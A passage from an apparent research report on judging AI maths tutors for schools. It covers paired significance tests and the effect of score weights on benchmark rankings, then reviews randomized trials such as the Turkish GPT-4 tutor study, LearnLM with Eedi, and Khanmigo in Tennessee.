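| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 81 | 9 |
| A wrong | 1 | 9 |

Only the ten problems on which the models disagree matter. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split of 9 to 1 or more extreme would happen about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this exact version of the test. For larger numbers of disagreements there is an approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives as

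χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b counts the problems only A solves and c those only B solves. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is (8 − 1)²/10 = 4.9.

The same totals could also arise if A alone solved 17 problems and B alone solved 9. Then χ² is 49/26, or about 1.9, and the eight-point lead could easily be due to chance. A study should therefore publish every model's result on every problem, since readers can't run a paired test from totals.

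The perfect scores in the Sofia study are an exception. Mistral (22B) solved every problem, so each problem that another model missed is a disagreement in Mistral's favour. A model that solved seven problems has one disagreement with Mistral, which gives p = 1. A model that solved four has four disagreements, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Only LLaMA 3.1, with seven disagreements, differs significantly from Mistral (p = 0.016).

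Even that result is weak after correcting for the number of comparisons. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and with so many tests, some will look significant by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 55, the next smallest by 54, and so on. The lowest possible p-value on eight problems is 0.008, when one model solves all of them and the other solves none, and the correction raises it to 0.43. This method therefore can't establish a difference between any two of the eleven models with only eight problems.

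Much larger tests can also fail to separate models with similar scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points. The reanalysis had only each model's total score, which ruled out a paired test that might have found more of the gaps significant.

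Researchers planning a school study can estimate how many problems they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 95% and 90%, they need about 430 problems per model if each model gets different problems. If both models get the same problems, and exactly one model is correct on 7% of them, about 220 are enough.

Repeated runs also help, because a model's results on individual problems can change while its total hardly does. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 in a retest, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. To compare two models, researchers can average each model's score on each problem over several runs and then use a permutation test. The test swaps the two models' scores on a random selection of problems, repeats this thousands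 of times, and counts how often the gap between the models is at least as large as the real one.

### A recalculated analysis of variance

Stamenkova compared all eleven models at once using an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between models with the variation within each model's results. The study reports F(10, 77) = 15.42 and p < 0.001. F is much smaller when calculated from the published success rates.

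The models solved 64 of 88 problems in total. The sum of squares between models is 6.20, and within models it is 11.25. Dividing each by its degrees of freedom gives

F = (6.20 / 10) / (11.25 / 77) = 0.620 / 0.146 ≈ 4.2.

The reported value may come from a different quantity, such as the rubric marks, or from a mistake. The recalculated F still gives p < 0.001, which supports the conclusion that the models' success rates differ. But the difference comes from the four models that solved half the problems or fewer. Among the other seven, F is only 0.33, which is no evidence of a difference.

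This analysis treats the 88 answers as independent, although the models answered the same problems. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models, would be more suitable, but it needs the results for each problem.

### How weights decide the ranking

Language accounts for a third of the points in the quality score. A teacher who plans to rewrite the solutions might leave language out and divide the sum of the other three marks by 4, which changes the ranking considerably.

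| Model | Quality with language | Quality without language |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (123B) | 85.4% (1st) | 87.5% (joint 1st) |
| Mistral (22B) | 81.3% (joint 2nd) | 87.5% (joint 1st) |
| BgGPT (9B) | 81.3% (joint 2nd) | 75.0% (joint 4th) |
| BgGPT (27B) | 79.2% (4th) | 71.9% (6th) |
| Mathstral (7B) | 62.5% (5th) | 87.5% (joint 1st) |
| DeepSeek R1 (7B) | 54.2% (8th) | 75.0% (joint 4th) |

Mathstral's solutions are the same in both columns. The model scores higher than BgGPT (9B) whenever language counts for less than about 13% of the maximum score. The exam results can't be used to choose the weight, but for a pupil working alone, a weight of one third may well be better than 13%, since a solution half in English could be useless.

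The stated weights also differ from each mark's actual influence. Structure, curriculum fit and language each have a maximum of 2, but among the seven best solvers, structure marks vary by only 0.5 and language marks by 1.63. Language therefore contributes most to the differences between their total scores. If every model had written good Bulgarian, the language mark would hardly have affected the comparison, even with the same weight.

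Adding marks also lets strength in one area hide weakness in another. Mistral (7B) failed half the problems but earned 27 of its 42 quality points for its good Bulgarian.

### LiveK12Bench

*LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate composite score. It has 2,114 questions, 772 of them in mathematics and the rest in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from 200 Chinese high-school exam papers published in 2026. The benchmark can grow because a mostly automatic process turns new exam papers into test questions, which people then check. Questions are presented as text, as text with pictures, or as images of full exam pages on which the model has to find the right question.

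The exam score starts from the points a question is worth, V, and the points earned for correct answers, O. A panel of model judges then looks for three types of error: misread conditions, unsupported assumptions and invalid deductions. If X of these types occur, the process score is

P = V − τX, with τ = 3,

and the score for the question is

w × P × (O/V) + (1 − w) × O, with w = 0.5.

The overall exam score is the sum over all questions as a percentage of the available points. Substituting P into the second formula shows that each question earns

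O − wτX × (O/V).

The two weights affect the overall score only through their product, wτ = 1.5. When an answer is fully correct, each type of error lowers the score by 1.5 points whatever the question is worth, which is 30% of a 5-point question but 12.5% of a 12-point one. A wrong answer to a single-part question scores zero, so the earlier reply with one sign slip (k = −9) would get no points.

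The benchmark measures efficiency separately, through accuracy weighted by response length. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer of l tokens scores

1 + λ ln(4096/l), with λ = 0.15.

A right answer scores 1 at 4,096 tokens, about 0.90 at twice that length and about 1.10 at half that length. The combined score can therefore exceed the accuracy, as it does in mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy | Length-weighted accuracy | Process score | Overall exam score |
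|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2 | 94.6 | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2 | 84.8 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 | 79.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy but ranks eighth of eleven models once the score includes response length. The efficiency weight, λ, alone determines whether it or Claude Opus 4.6 leads. Recalculating from the table puts Claude first for any λ above about 0.013, and the chosen value is more than ten times that. GPT-5 Mini also ranks above GPT-5, although it solves fewer problems. That ranking may suit a company that pays for every token, but probably not a pupil who wants a correct answer.

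### GPT-5's fall from 79 to 53

Wang, Yin and colleagues report that GPT-5's score drops from 79 to 53 out of 100 when process and efficiency both count. None of their tables contains that pair of numbers, and none of their formulas combines the process penalty with response length. In the tables, GPT-5's averages over the four subjects are 71 for accuracy and 64 for the overall exam score.

If the process penalty caused the whole 26-point fall, the fall would be proportional to τ. Halving τ to 1.5 would then leave GPT-5 at 66, and setting τ to 1 would leave it at about 70. The length weighting can explain very little of the fall, since it changes GPT-5's accuracy by less than two points in every subject. A tight cap on response length could have a larger effect. On a set of long problems, a cap of about 3,200 tokens roughly halved most models' accuracy.

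In mathematics, GPT-5's exam score is higher than its accuracy because the exam score gives partial credit. The exam score is 88.1 before the process penalty and 85.5 after it, and doubling τ would lower it only to about 83. The large drops from accuracy to exam score are in chemistry (59 to 44) and biology (72 to 54), so the headline describes GPT-5's school mathematics poorly.

The effect of full-page images is also hard to judge. On 200 questions with complicated layouts, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 60% right from page images. Wang, Yin and colleagues present this as a fall of 28 points from 88.3%, the model's accuracy on all the mathematics questions in the ordinary format. But the 200 questions cover all four subjects, and their layouts were chosen to be difficult. A fair comparison would give a model the same questions in both formats.

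The evidence from new exam papers has a similar weakness. Five models scored higher on papers from June 2025 than on those from March 2026, and GPT-5's mathematics score was 7.9 points higher on the older papers. Wang, Yin and colleagues read this as a sign of contamination. However, GPT-5 came out only two months after the older papers, so its training data is unlikely to have included them. It is at least as likely that the older papers were easier, and the comparison has no pupils' scores with which to adjust for difficulty.

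QQ-MM's code page for *LiveK12Bench* lists only the twelve models from the original study, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones. GPT-5.5's high score on the Math Kangaroo images suggests that newer models would also read exam pages better. The code is public, so anyone running a school study can test current models and add their own exam papers.

### One number or a table

A composite is reasonable when its weights come from outside the study, as when an exam board sets the points for each question in advance. Even a plain average involves a choice of weights. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) reports one average that weights every question equally and another that weights every topic area equally. On the Kazakh exam, Claude leads Llama by 0.7 percentage points when questions are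 weighted equally and by 2.4 when topics are.

Response time is particularly awkward to add because a study has to convert seconds into points. One common method gives the slowest model zero and scores the others by how much faster they are. In the Vals AI results cited earlier, GPT-5 had 96.0% accuracy and a response time of 32 seconds, while GPT-5 Mini had 94.8% and 12 seconds. With 95% of the weight on accuracy and 5% on speed, Mini wins by 93.2 to 91.2. If Qwen 3, at 143 seconds, joins the comparison, both faster models gain speed points and GPT-5 wins by 95.1 to 94.6, even though the accuracy and response times of GPT-5 and Mini are the same as before.

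A table of separate scores avoids this problem and can still narrow the choice. If one model is at least as good as another on every score and better on one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. In the Sofia study, this rules out seven of the eleven models, leaving Mistral (22B), Mistral (123B), Mathstral and BgGPT (9B). DeepSeek R1, for example, is ruled out because Mistral (22B) matches or beats it on every score. The study used only eight problems, so a model could be ruled out by chance.

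The school can then set minimum scores, for example for accuracy and language, and compare cost or speed among the models that pass. If it still wants a single number, it should choose the weights before seeing the results and check whether another reasonable set of weights ranks the same model first.

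## Testing whether pupils learn from a model tutor

A model can score highest on accuracy, steps, speed and guidance and still leave pupils no better at mathematics. To find out whether pupils learn, researchers have to let some use the model, give others something else, and later test everyone without help. This takes weeks of school time, so such trials are much rarer than benchmarks.

### Designing the trial

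If a school lets pupils choose whether to use a tutoring tool, the users will probably include more of the keen pupils, who would have done better in the exam anyway. Random assignment prevents this by spreading keen pupils across both groups. The main analysis should then keep every pupil in their assigned group, even those who never opened the tool, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Dropping the non-users would leave the group with the tool with a larger share of keen pupils than the other group.

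The meaning of the result depends on what the comparison group does. Almost any tool with exercises will look useful if the comparison group gets no practice. To find out what the AI adds, researchers need to give the comparison group the same exercises without it. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that when researchers made this comparison for Khanmigo, pupils who had the AI tutor as well as Khan Academy's exercises did no better in mathematics than pupils with the exercises alone.

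A test of learning must come after the help has ended, because marks earned during practice measure the pupil and the tutor together. A pupil asked which k gives x² − 6x + k = 0 a repeated root can type the question into a chatbot, copy out k = 9 and get full marks. The test should measure what the pupil can do later without the model, such as solving the same problem on paper for x² − 10x + k = 0. A test a week or more later is better than one the same day, because pupils may soon forget what they have just practised.

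Trials often assign whole classes, since it is awkward to give laptops to half a room. Pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and each other's disruptions, so their results are alike, and each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from elsewhere would. With m pupils per class, and a share ρ of the variation in scores lying between classes, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of

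1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 pupils per class and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. Researchers who ignore this will too often mistake chance differences for real effects. Adjusting for pupils' earlier marks recovers some of the lost precision. If one school gets the tool and another doesn't, researchers can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the school, however many pupils take part.

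### The experiment in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial in high-school mathematics in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, sets out the design and the detailed results.

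Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. A teacher first went over a topic, such as combinatorics. The pupils then practised on exercises, and finally sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem called for much the same idea as one of the exercises. The classes differed only in the help available during practice:

- control classes had their textbook and notes
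- "GPT Base" classes also had a chat with GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a prompt that told it to act as a tutor and help solve the exercise
- "GPT Tutor" classes had the same chat, but the prompt also contained the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on feedback, and told the model to give hints without giving the answer

The school places pupils in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions. They left the honours classes out of the main analysis because the school doesn't fill those at random. Independent graders marked the work using a rubric written by teachers. Both the practice and the exam counted towards grades, so pupils had a reason to try, but also to get the practice answers from the chatbot.

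Bastani and colleagues estimated the effects with a regression of the form

score = β₁ × Base + β₂ × Tutor + β₃ × previous grade + adjustments + error.

Base is 1 for pupils in GPT Base classes and 0 for everyone else, and Tutor is coded the same way. β₁ and β₂ are therefore the effects of the two chatbots compared with the control classes. The regression adjusts for session, grader, grade level and teacher. The standard errors allow for pupils in the same class having similar results. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

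| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Control classes, average score | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +0.137 (+48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +0.361 (+127%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

The percentages are relative to the control average, so the 17% fall is about 5 marks out of 100 (from 32 to 27), or about 0.2 standard deviations of the exam scores. If a company published only the practice column, both chatbots would look successful.

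GPT Tutor removed nearly all of the harm, but its pupils did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook, even though the tool had more than doubled practice scores. The estimated difference in exam scores has a standard error of 0.013, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.02, so the trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 2 marks out of 100.

Pupils' perceptions did not match their exam results. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Pupils' own reports of how much they learned therefore cannot replace an exam. Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between weak and strong pupils during practice, but the gap did not narrow significantly on the exam.

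The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial can't show what pupils remembered a week later. It also covers one school and a model from 2023. Other trials have found benefits. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use only after reading on their own, or an AI tutor without that restriction. They report that the tutor improved learning. Both results can be right, because university students preparing for an exam with rewards may use a chatbot quite differently from a class of fifteen-year-olds.

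### Why one model produced two results

Both chatbots in Turkey ran on GPT-4, so any benchmark score for the model would have been the same for both. The two differences were that GPT Tutor's prompt contained the right answer and that GPT Tutor did not give pupils that answer. Either difference could explain why pupils who used GPT Tutor did better on the exam than those who used GPT Base.

Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent it most often, ten times for each of the 57 exercises. It was right only 51% of the time. About 42% of its replies contained a logical error and 8% an arithmetic error.

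If these mistakes had misled pupils, exam scores should have fallen most on the problems whose matching exercise GPT Base tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues tested this with a second regression. With L for the share of replies with a logical error on an exercise and A for the share with an arithmetic error, their estimates of GPT Base's effect are

practice: 0.362 − 0.448L − 0.492A

exam: −0.035 − 0.029L − 0.099A.

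At the average error rates, L = 0.42 and A = 0.08, the estimated effects are +0.135 on practice and −0.055 on the exam, very close to the main results. For a chatbot that never makes a mistake, L and A are both zero, and the effects are +0.362 on practice and −0.035 on the exam. By these estimates, perfect accuracy would have more than doubled the benefit during practice but left about two thirds of the harm on the exam.

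The exam estimates are rough. The standard error on −0.035 is 0.027, so an always-correct chatbot might have done no harm. But the chatbot's errors clearly affected practice and had, at most, a weak effect on the exam. This favours Bastani and colleagues' preferred explanation, that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and skipped the work from which they would have learned. Their analysis of how pupils used the chat also supports this.

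Current models would get very few of these exercises wrong, so the relevant case is L = A = 0. A pupil can now copy a correct answer almost every time, so the prompt and the pupil's habits probably matter more than further gains in accuracy. The GPT Tutor prompt also had advantages that a general homework tool lacks. Teachers had prepared notes on every exercise, and adults in the room made sure pupils didn't open another chatbot to get the answer.

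### LearnLM in five UK schools

GPT Tutor prevented harm, but a school would want a tutor that helps pupils learn more. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the most promising result for such a tutor. Eedi runs a mathematics platform that many UK schools use in lessons, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools.

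Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. Pupils were randomly assigned to get either written hints prepared for that mistake or a chat with a tutor. Each time a pupil in the chat group started a session, the tutor was randomly chosen to be a human expert or LearnLM. LearnLM was prompted to use questions to guide pupils to their own mistake, and the prompt included the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

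A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change or replace it before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. The tutors later found five factual errors in all the drafts, and nothing harmful.

The table shows the percentage of successes after each kind of help, with the rate expected from guessing.

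| Test | Written hints | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 33.3 |
| Any attempt right after the help | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 | 66.7 |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 | 25 |

The guessing rate in the middle row is high because pupils had up to three attempts. They could retry the original question with three options left, then try a new four-option question twice. A pupil who guesses every time fails all three with probability 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3.

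Only the last row shows how pupils did on a new problem without help, and the differences there are much smaller. Pupils with human tutors outperformed those given written hints by 26 percentage points on the question just discussed, but by 4.5 points on the next topic. Supervised LearnLM's lead over hints fell from 28 points to 10. If the trial had measured only the corrected question, it would have greatly overestimated the benefit of both kinds of tutoring.

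The team's Bayesian analysis gives a probability above 99.9% that pupils did better on the next topic with supervised LearnLM than with hints. Supervised LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points and a 93.6% probability that the lead is real. A reader challenged this result because the separate intervals for the two groups overlap. Eedi correctly replied that overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, but the interval for the difference itself includes zero.

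The outcome is also a single multiple-choice question on the next topic in a sequence, which is weak evidence of how pupils would do in an end-of-term exam. The design couldn't have tested much more than that, because a pupil could chat with a human in one session and LearnLM in the next, so any later exam result would reflect both.

### One tutor or two

Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* summary of the trial mentions the supervising tutors but still suggests that AI can work as a reliable instructional tool "on its own", which the trial didn't test. A reader commenting on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* argues instead that a pupil with supervised AI has two tutors, so of course the results improve.

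Supervisors changed LearnLM's messages so often that, if the changes fell at random, a conversation with ten LearnLM messages would have only a 5% chance (0.744¹⁰) of reaching the pupil unedited. Many of the changes addressed problems that wouldn't appear in an error count. About 44% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, and another 20% adjusted the tone. Without those edits, some pupils might have given up.

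The objection is less convincing as an explanation of the whole result. The human tutors in the comparison group were also experts, and it isn't obvious that a second expert would add 5.5 points. The supervisors also may not have given each pupil more attention, since 14 of the 17 said LearnLM's most useful feature was helping them with several pupils at once.

Eedi's working hypothesis is that LearnLM made pupils reason through their mistakes, while experienced teachers tended to diagnose the misconception and fix it as fast as possible. If so, human tutors might do just as well after some training in asking questions.

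Adding two groups to the study would resolve most of this uncertainty. In one, LearnLM would reply without supervision, at least on topics where its earlier drafts had proved safe. In the other, a second human would check a human tutor's messages. If pupils still learned more from supervised LearnLM than from two humans, the second tutor couldn't fully explain the difference. Until those groups are tested, the result supports buying a service in which trained staff check an AI's messages, and a school should include the cost of those staff.

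A larger trial is testing whether the gains last. According to Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), its entry in a public trial registry (number 18079), the plan was to assign about 1,200 pupils from 10 schools to one of four groups for a whole term, from April to June 2026:

- written hints and practice (225 pupils)
- supervised AI that knows only about the current question and mistake (375)
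- supervised AI that also knows the pupil's past results and misconceptions (375)
- a human tutor (225)

The main outcome is the change in pupils' scores on STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company, which is a much better measure than a single question from Eedi's own platform. Each pupil also stays in one group for the term, so the final test can be linked to one kind of help. But both AI groups have human supervisors, so the two-tutors objection applies to this trial too.

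The registry entry dates from April 2026, before the term ended, and contains no results. According to the entry, the trial has a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI groups, and a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. So even if the trial finds no significant difference between the two AI groups, access to the pupil's history could still have a small benefit.

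### A teacher, an AI tutor or a search engine

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge compared an unsupervised AI tutor with a human teacher in an experiment published in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* in November 2026. The experiment measured how pupils respond to hard problems. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, highlights the article's focus on pupils' effort.

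Ennion (2025), in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, describes a study in which pupils aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college were given eight questions chosen to be too hard for their level. The pupils were randomly assigned to a human teacher, Tutor Me (a simplified version of Khanmigo) or the open internet. They could choose how many questions to attempt and how much help to use.

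The Chinese news agency Xinhua summarised the results in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* ("Study: AI tutoring falls short of teachers in helping students master hard problems", 2026). Pupils answered the questions in two 20-minute rounds. Both the teacher and the AI gave prompts rather than answers, and the search engine's AI features were switched off. The analysis used answers from 149 pupils and questionnaires from 154.

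Pupils with the teacher solved the most problems, though Xinhua's report doesn't give the numbers. Their ratings of how hard the questions were also fell the most between the rounds. Pupils with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort in the second round than pupils with the teacher. In Ennion's interpretation, the AI seems to help pupils keep going, while a teacher is better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. Pupils with the AI may instead have had to work harder because its help was less useful. The three groups didn't differ significantly in their willingness to choose hard questions afterwards.

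After the task, 5.8% of the pupils with the teacher said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI and 32% of those with the search engine. These percentages match 3 of 52, 10 of 52 and 16 of 50 pupils, and those group sizes add up to the 154 questionnaires. If those are the counts, chance could still explain the difference between the teacher and the AI (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test), but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the teacher and the search engine.

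Pupils could get help throughout, so the number of problems they solved is a practice score. In Turkey, GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without improving exam scores, so higher practice scores with a human teacher don't show that pupils learned more. They may well have, but finding out would require a test without help the following week. Ennion's account also mentions funding for one human teacher. If that teacher supported the whole group, the result partly reflects one person's skill. The researchers also caution that the experiment took place at a single college.

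Cambridge University Press & Assessment's release *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, issued on 1 December 2026, describes teaching mathematics with AI as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The same day, Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* reported on a study in which one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. The government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils, but researchers told the magazine that the evidence base was "lacking".

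The release and the Ennion experiment probably concern different studies. The release credits the research to Cambridge University Press & Assessment, whereas Ennion and McLellan work at the Faculty of Education. The release also covers speed, accuracy and feedback, while the experiment covers effort and stress. The two are easy to confuse because they share the Cambridge name and are dated a week apart, and it isn't certain whether they are linked.

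The release's summary gives no sample size or effect. "Less effective" might refer to pupils' scores on a later exam, their success during practice or experts' opinions of the tutoring, and these measures can lead to different conclusions about the same tool. Without knowing which one it means, a school shouldn't count the release as a second trial in which pupils learned less from AI.

### Whether benchmark scores predict learning

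Companies and researchers often assume that a model with higher test scores will make a better tutor. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* similarly predicts that automatically produced tutors will be effective in the subjects where a model scores highly on tests. In the paper's experiment, 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. The ChatGPT group's scores rose by 17%, compared with about 2% for the group without hints, and the difference between the ChatGPT and human-hint groups wasn't significant.

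Accuracy is a reasonable minimum requirement for a model tutor, because a worked solution with a mistake is a poor hint. But a higher accuracy score doesn't necessarily mean that pupils learn more. Both chatbots in the Turkish trial ran on GPT-4 but affected learning differently, so the model's score alone isn't enough to judge a tutor.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, is the closest thing to a comparison across models. It found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, although GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. It suggests that the teaching tasks rarely needed abilities the older model lacked, which is plausible and is what the ceiling effect on school problems would predict. However, the studies also differed in their students, tasks and tests, and those differences could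 hide a real benefit from the better model.

A proper test would randomly assign pupils to different models within the same trial. It would need many models, because each one supplies only one point on a graph of benchmark score against learning. With five models, the correlation would have to reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten, 0.63 would be enough.

It would need a lot of pupils too. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two models, the number of pupils per model is about

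2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) ÷ d²,

where R² is the share of the variation in final scores that an earlier test explains. Eedi Labs assumed a share of one half for its new trial. With that value and d = 0.1, each model needs about 780 pupils, or 7,800 for ten models. For d = 0.2, about 200 pupils per model are enough. These numbers assume that chance assigns each pupil individually. Assigning whole classes would require more.

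All the models would have to run in the same interface, each with at least two prompts, one that lets the model give full solutions and one that tells it to withhold them. Researchers could then separate the model's effect on learning from the prompt's. The models should range from ones that still make mistakes on the course's problems to ones that solve them all. If every model scored 98%, the trial could not show how well pupils learn from one that scores 80%.

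The same trial could show which of the other scores are worth collecting. Researchers would measure response time during the lessons and have teachers rate a sample of the conversations without knowing which model was tutoring. If the ratings predicted results on the later exam better than accuracy did, researchers would have a good reason to pay for teachers' time in future studies.

A trial on this scale takes a school term or more, and companies replace their models faster than that. By the time the LearnLM results came out, Google was advising schools and developers to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which incorporated LearnLM's training. Researchers could start more quickly by assigning models at random within an existing tutoring platform and recording whether pupils get the next question right on their own, as Khan Academy does in its Khanmigo experiments. They could then give a delayed exam only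 to pupils using the few models and prompts that looked best, and to a group with no AI.

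## What happens when pupils use these tools in ordinary study

In ordinary study, a pupil has to open the tutor, say where they are stuck and then do the thinking. If pupils are free to ignore the tutor, its average benefit is roughly

share of mistakes after which pupils use it × gain per use.

If a tutor raises the chance of a correct next answer by 8 percentage points, but pupils use it after only 17% of their mistakes, the average gain over all mistakes is about 1.4 points. The 8-point and 17% figures are close to results from two experiments in the same Tennessee school district. A better model might raise the gain per use, but a test of the model alone can't measure how often pupils use it.

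### Khanmigo in remedial lessons

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises. Khanmigo was available in a chat window and gave hints and questions but no answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

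Pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. The table shows the effect on a standardised mathematics test, in standard deviations.

| School year | Effect on all assigned pupils | Standard error | Implied effect of full participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| 2025–26 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.142 |
| Both | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.089 |

An effect of 0.084 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The difference between the two years could easily be due to chance. The main estimate, which pools all five terms, has a p-value of 0.04 or 0.05, depending on the method, so the evidence for any gain is fairly weak.

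In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the figure of 0.14. He describes it as the result for pupils who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year, but the researchers did not analyse those pupils separately. They took the effect on all pupils assigned to the programme and divided it by about 0.6, the average share of the time that assigned pupils were still in it. The figure of 0.14 is too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit.

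The trial can't separate Khanmigo's effect from that of the exercises, because no group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Barshay concludes that the tutor added nothing by comparing the trial with other studies. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found 0.0047 on average, and 0.0086 in the classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The exercises alone could therefore explain the whole gain, but the 0.0072 estimate has a standard error of 0.0040, so the tutor could also have made a modest contribution.

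### How little pupils asked

The chat logs suggest that any such contribution was small. They cover 563 pupils in the second year, 96% of whom wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted all 94,485 messages by type.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
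| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

Pupils sent, on average, about 24 messages each over the school year that contained a question or a step of reasoning. The short answers are harder to interpret, because a pupil who types only "48" may be making little effort, but Khanmigo often asks questions that need only a short reply.

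For most of the trial, pupils had to click to open the chat. In January 2026 Khan Academy made it open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote. Pupils still had to start the conversation themselves. According to Barshay, Khanmigo now appears after a wrong answer and works through the problem with the pupil, and Khan plans to give pupils credit for using it after a mistake. The results don't cover this redesign, which reached schools after the trial ended.

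Pupils have also used other tools less than planned. LA School Report describes an AI tutoring programme in which pupils were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen pupil who wants a good tutor, but that most pupils don't use it that way.

Use was higher when teachers set the problems. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, a practice site with an AI tutor that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona could use. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, though only 6% used the site for half an hour a week or more. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who did less. They may have been more motivated, so this doesn't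 show that Goblins caused the difference.

### NUMI: a tutor that starts after a mistake

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a tutor that doesn't wait for the pupil to ask. They built NUMI, a practice platform with videos and exercises, and 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 used it for one lesson in March 2026. The platform randomly gave each pupil:

- one of two topics for their grade
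- an AI tutor, or the same software without it
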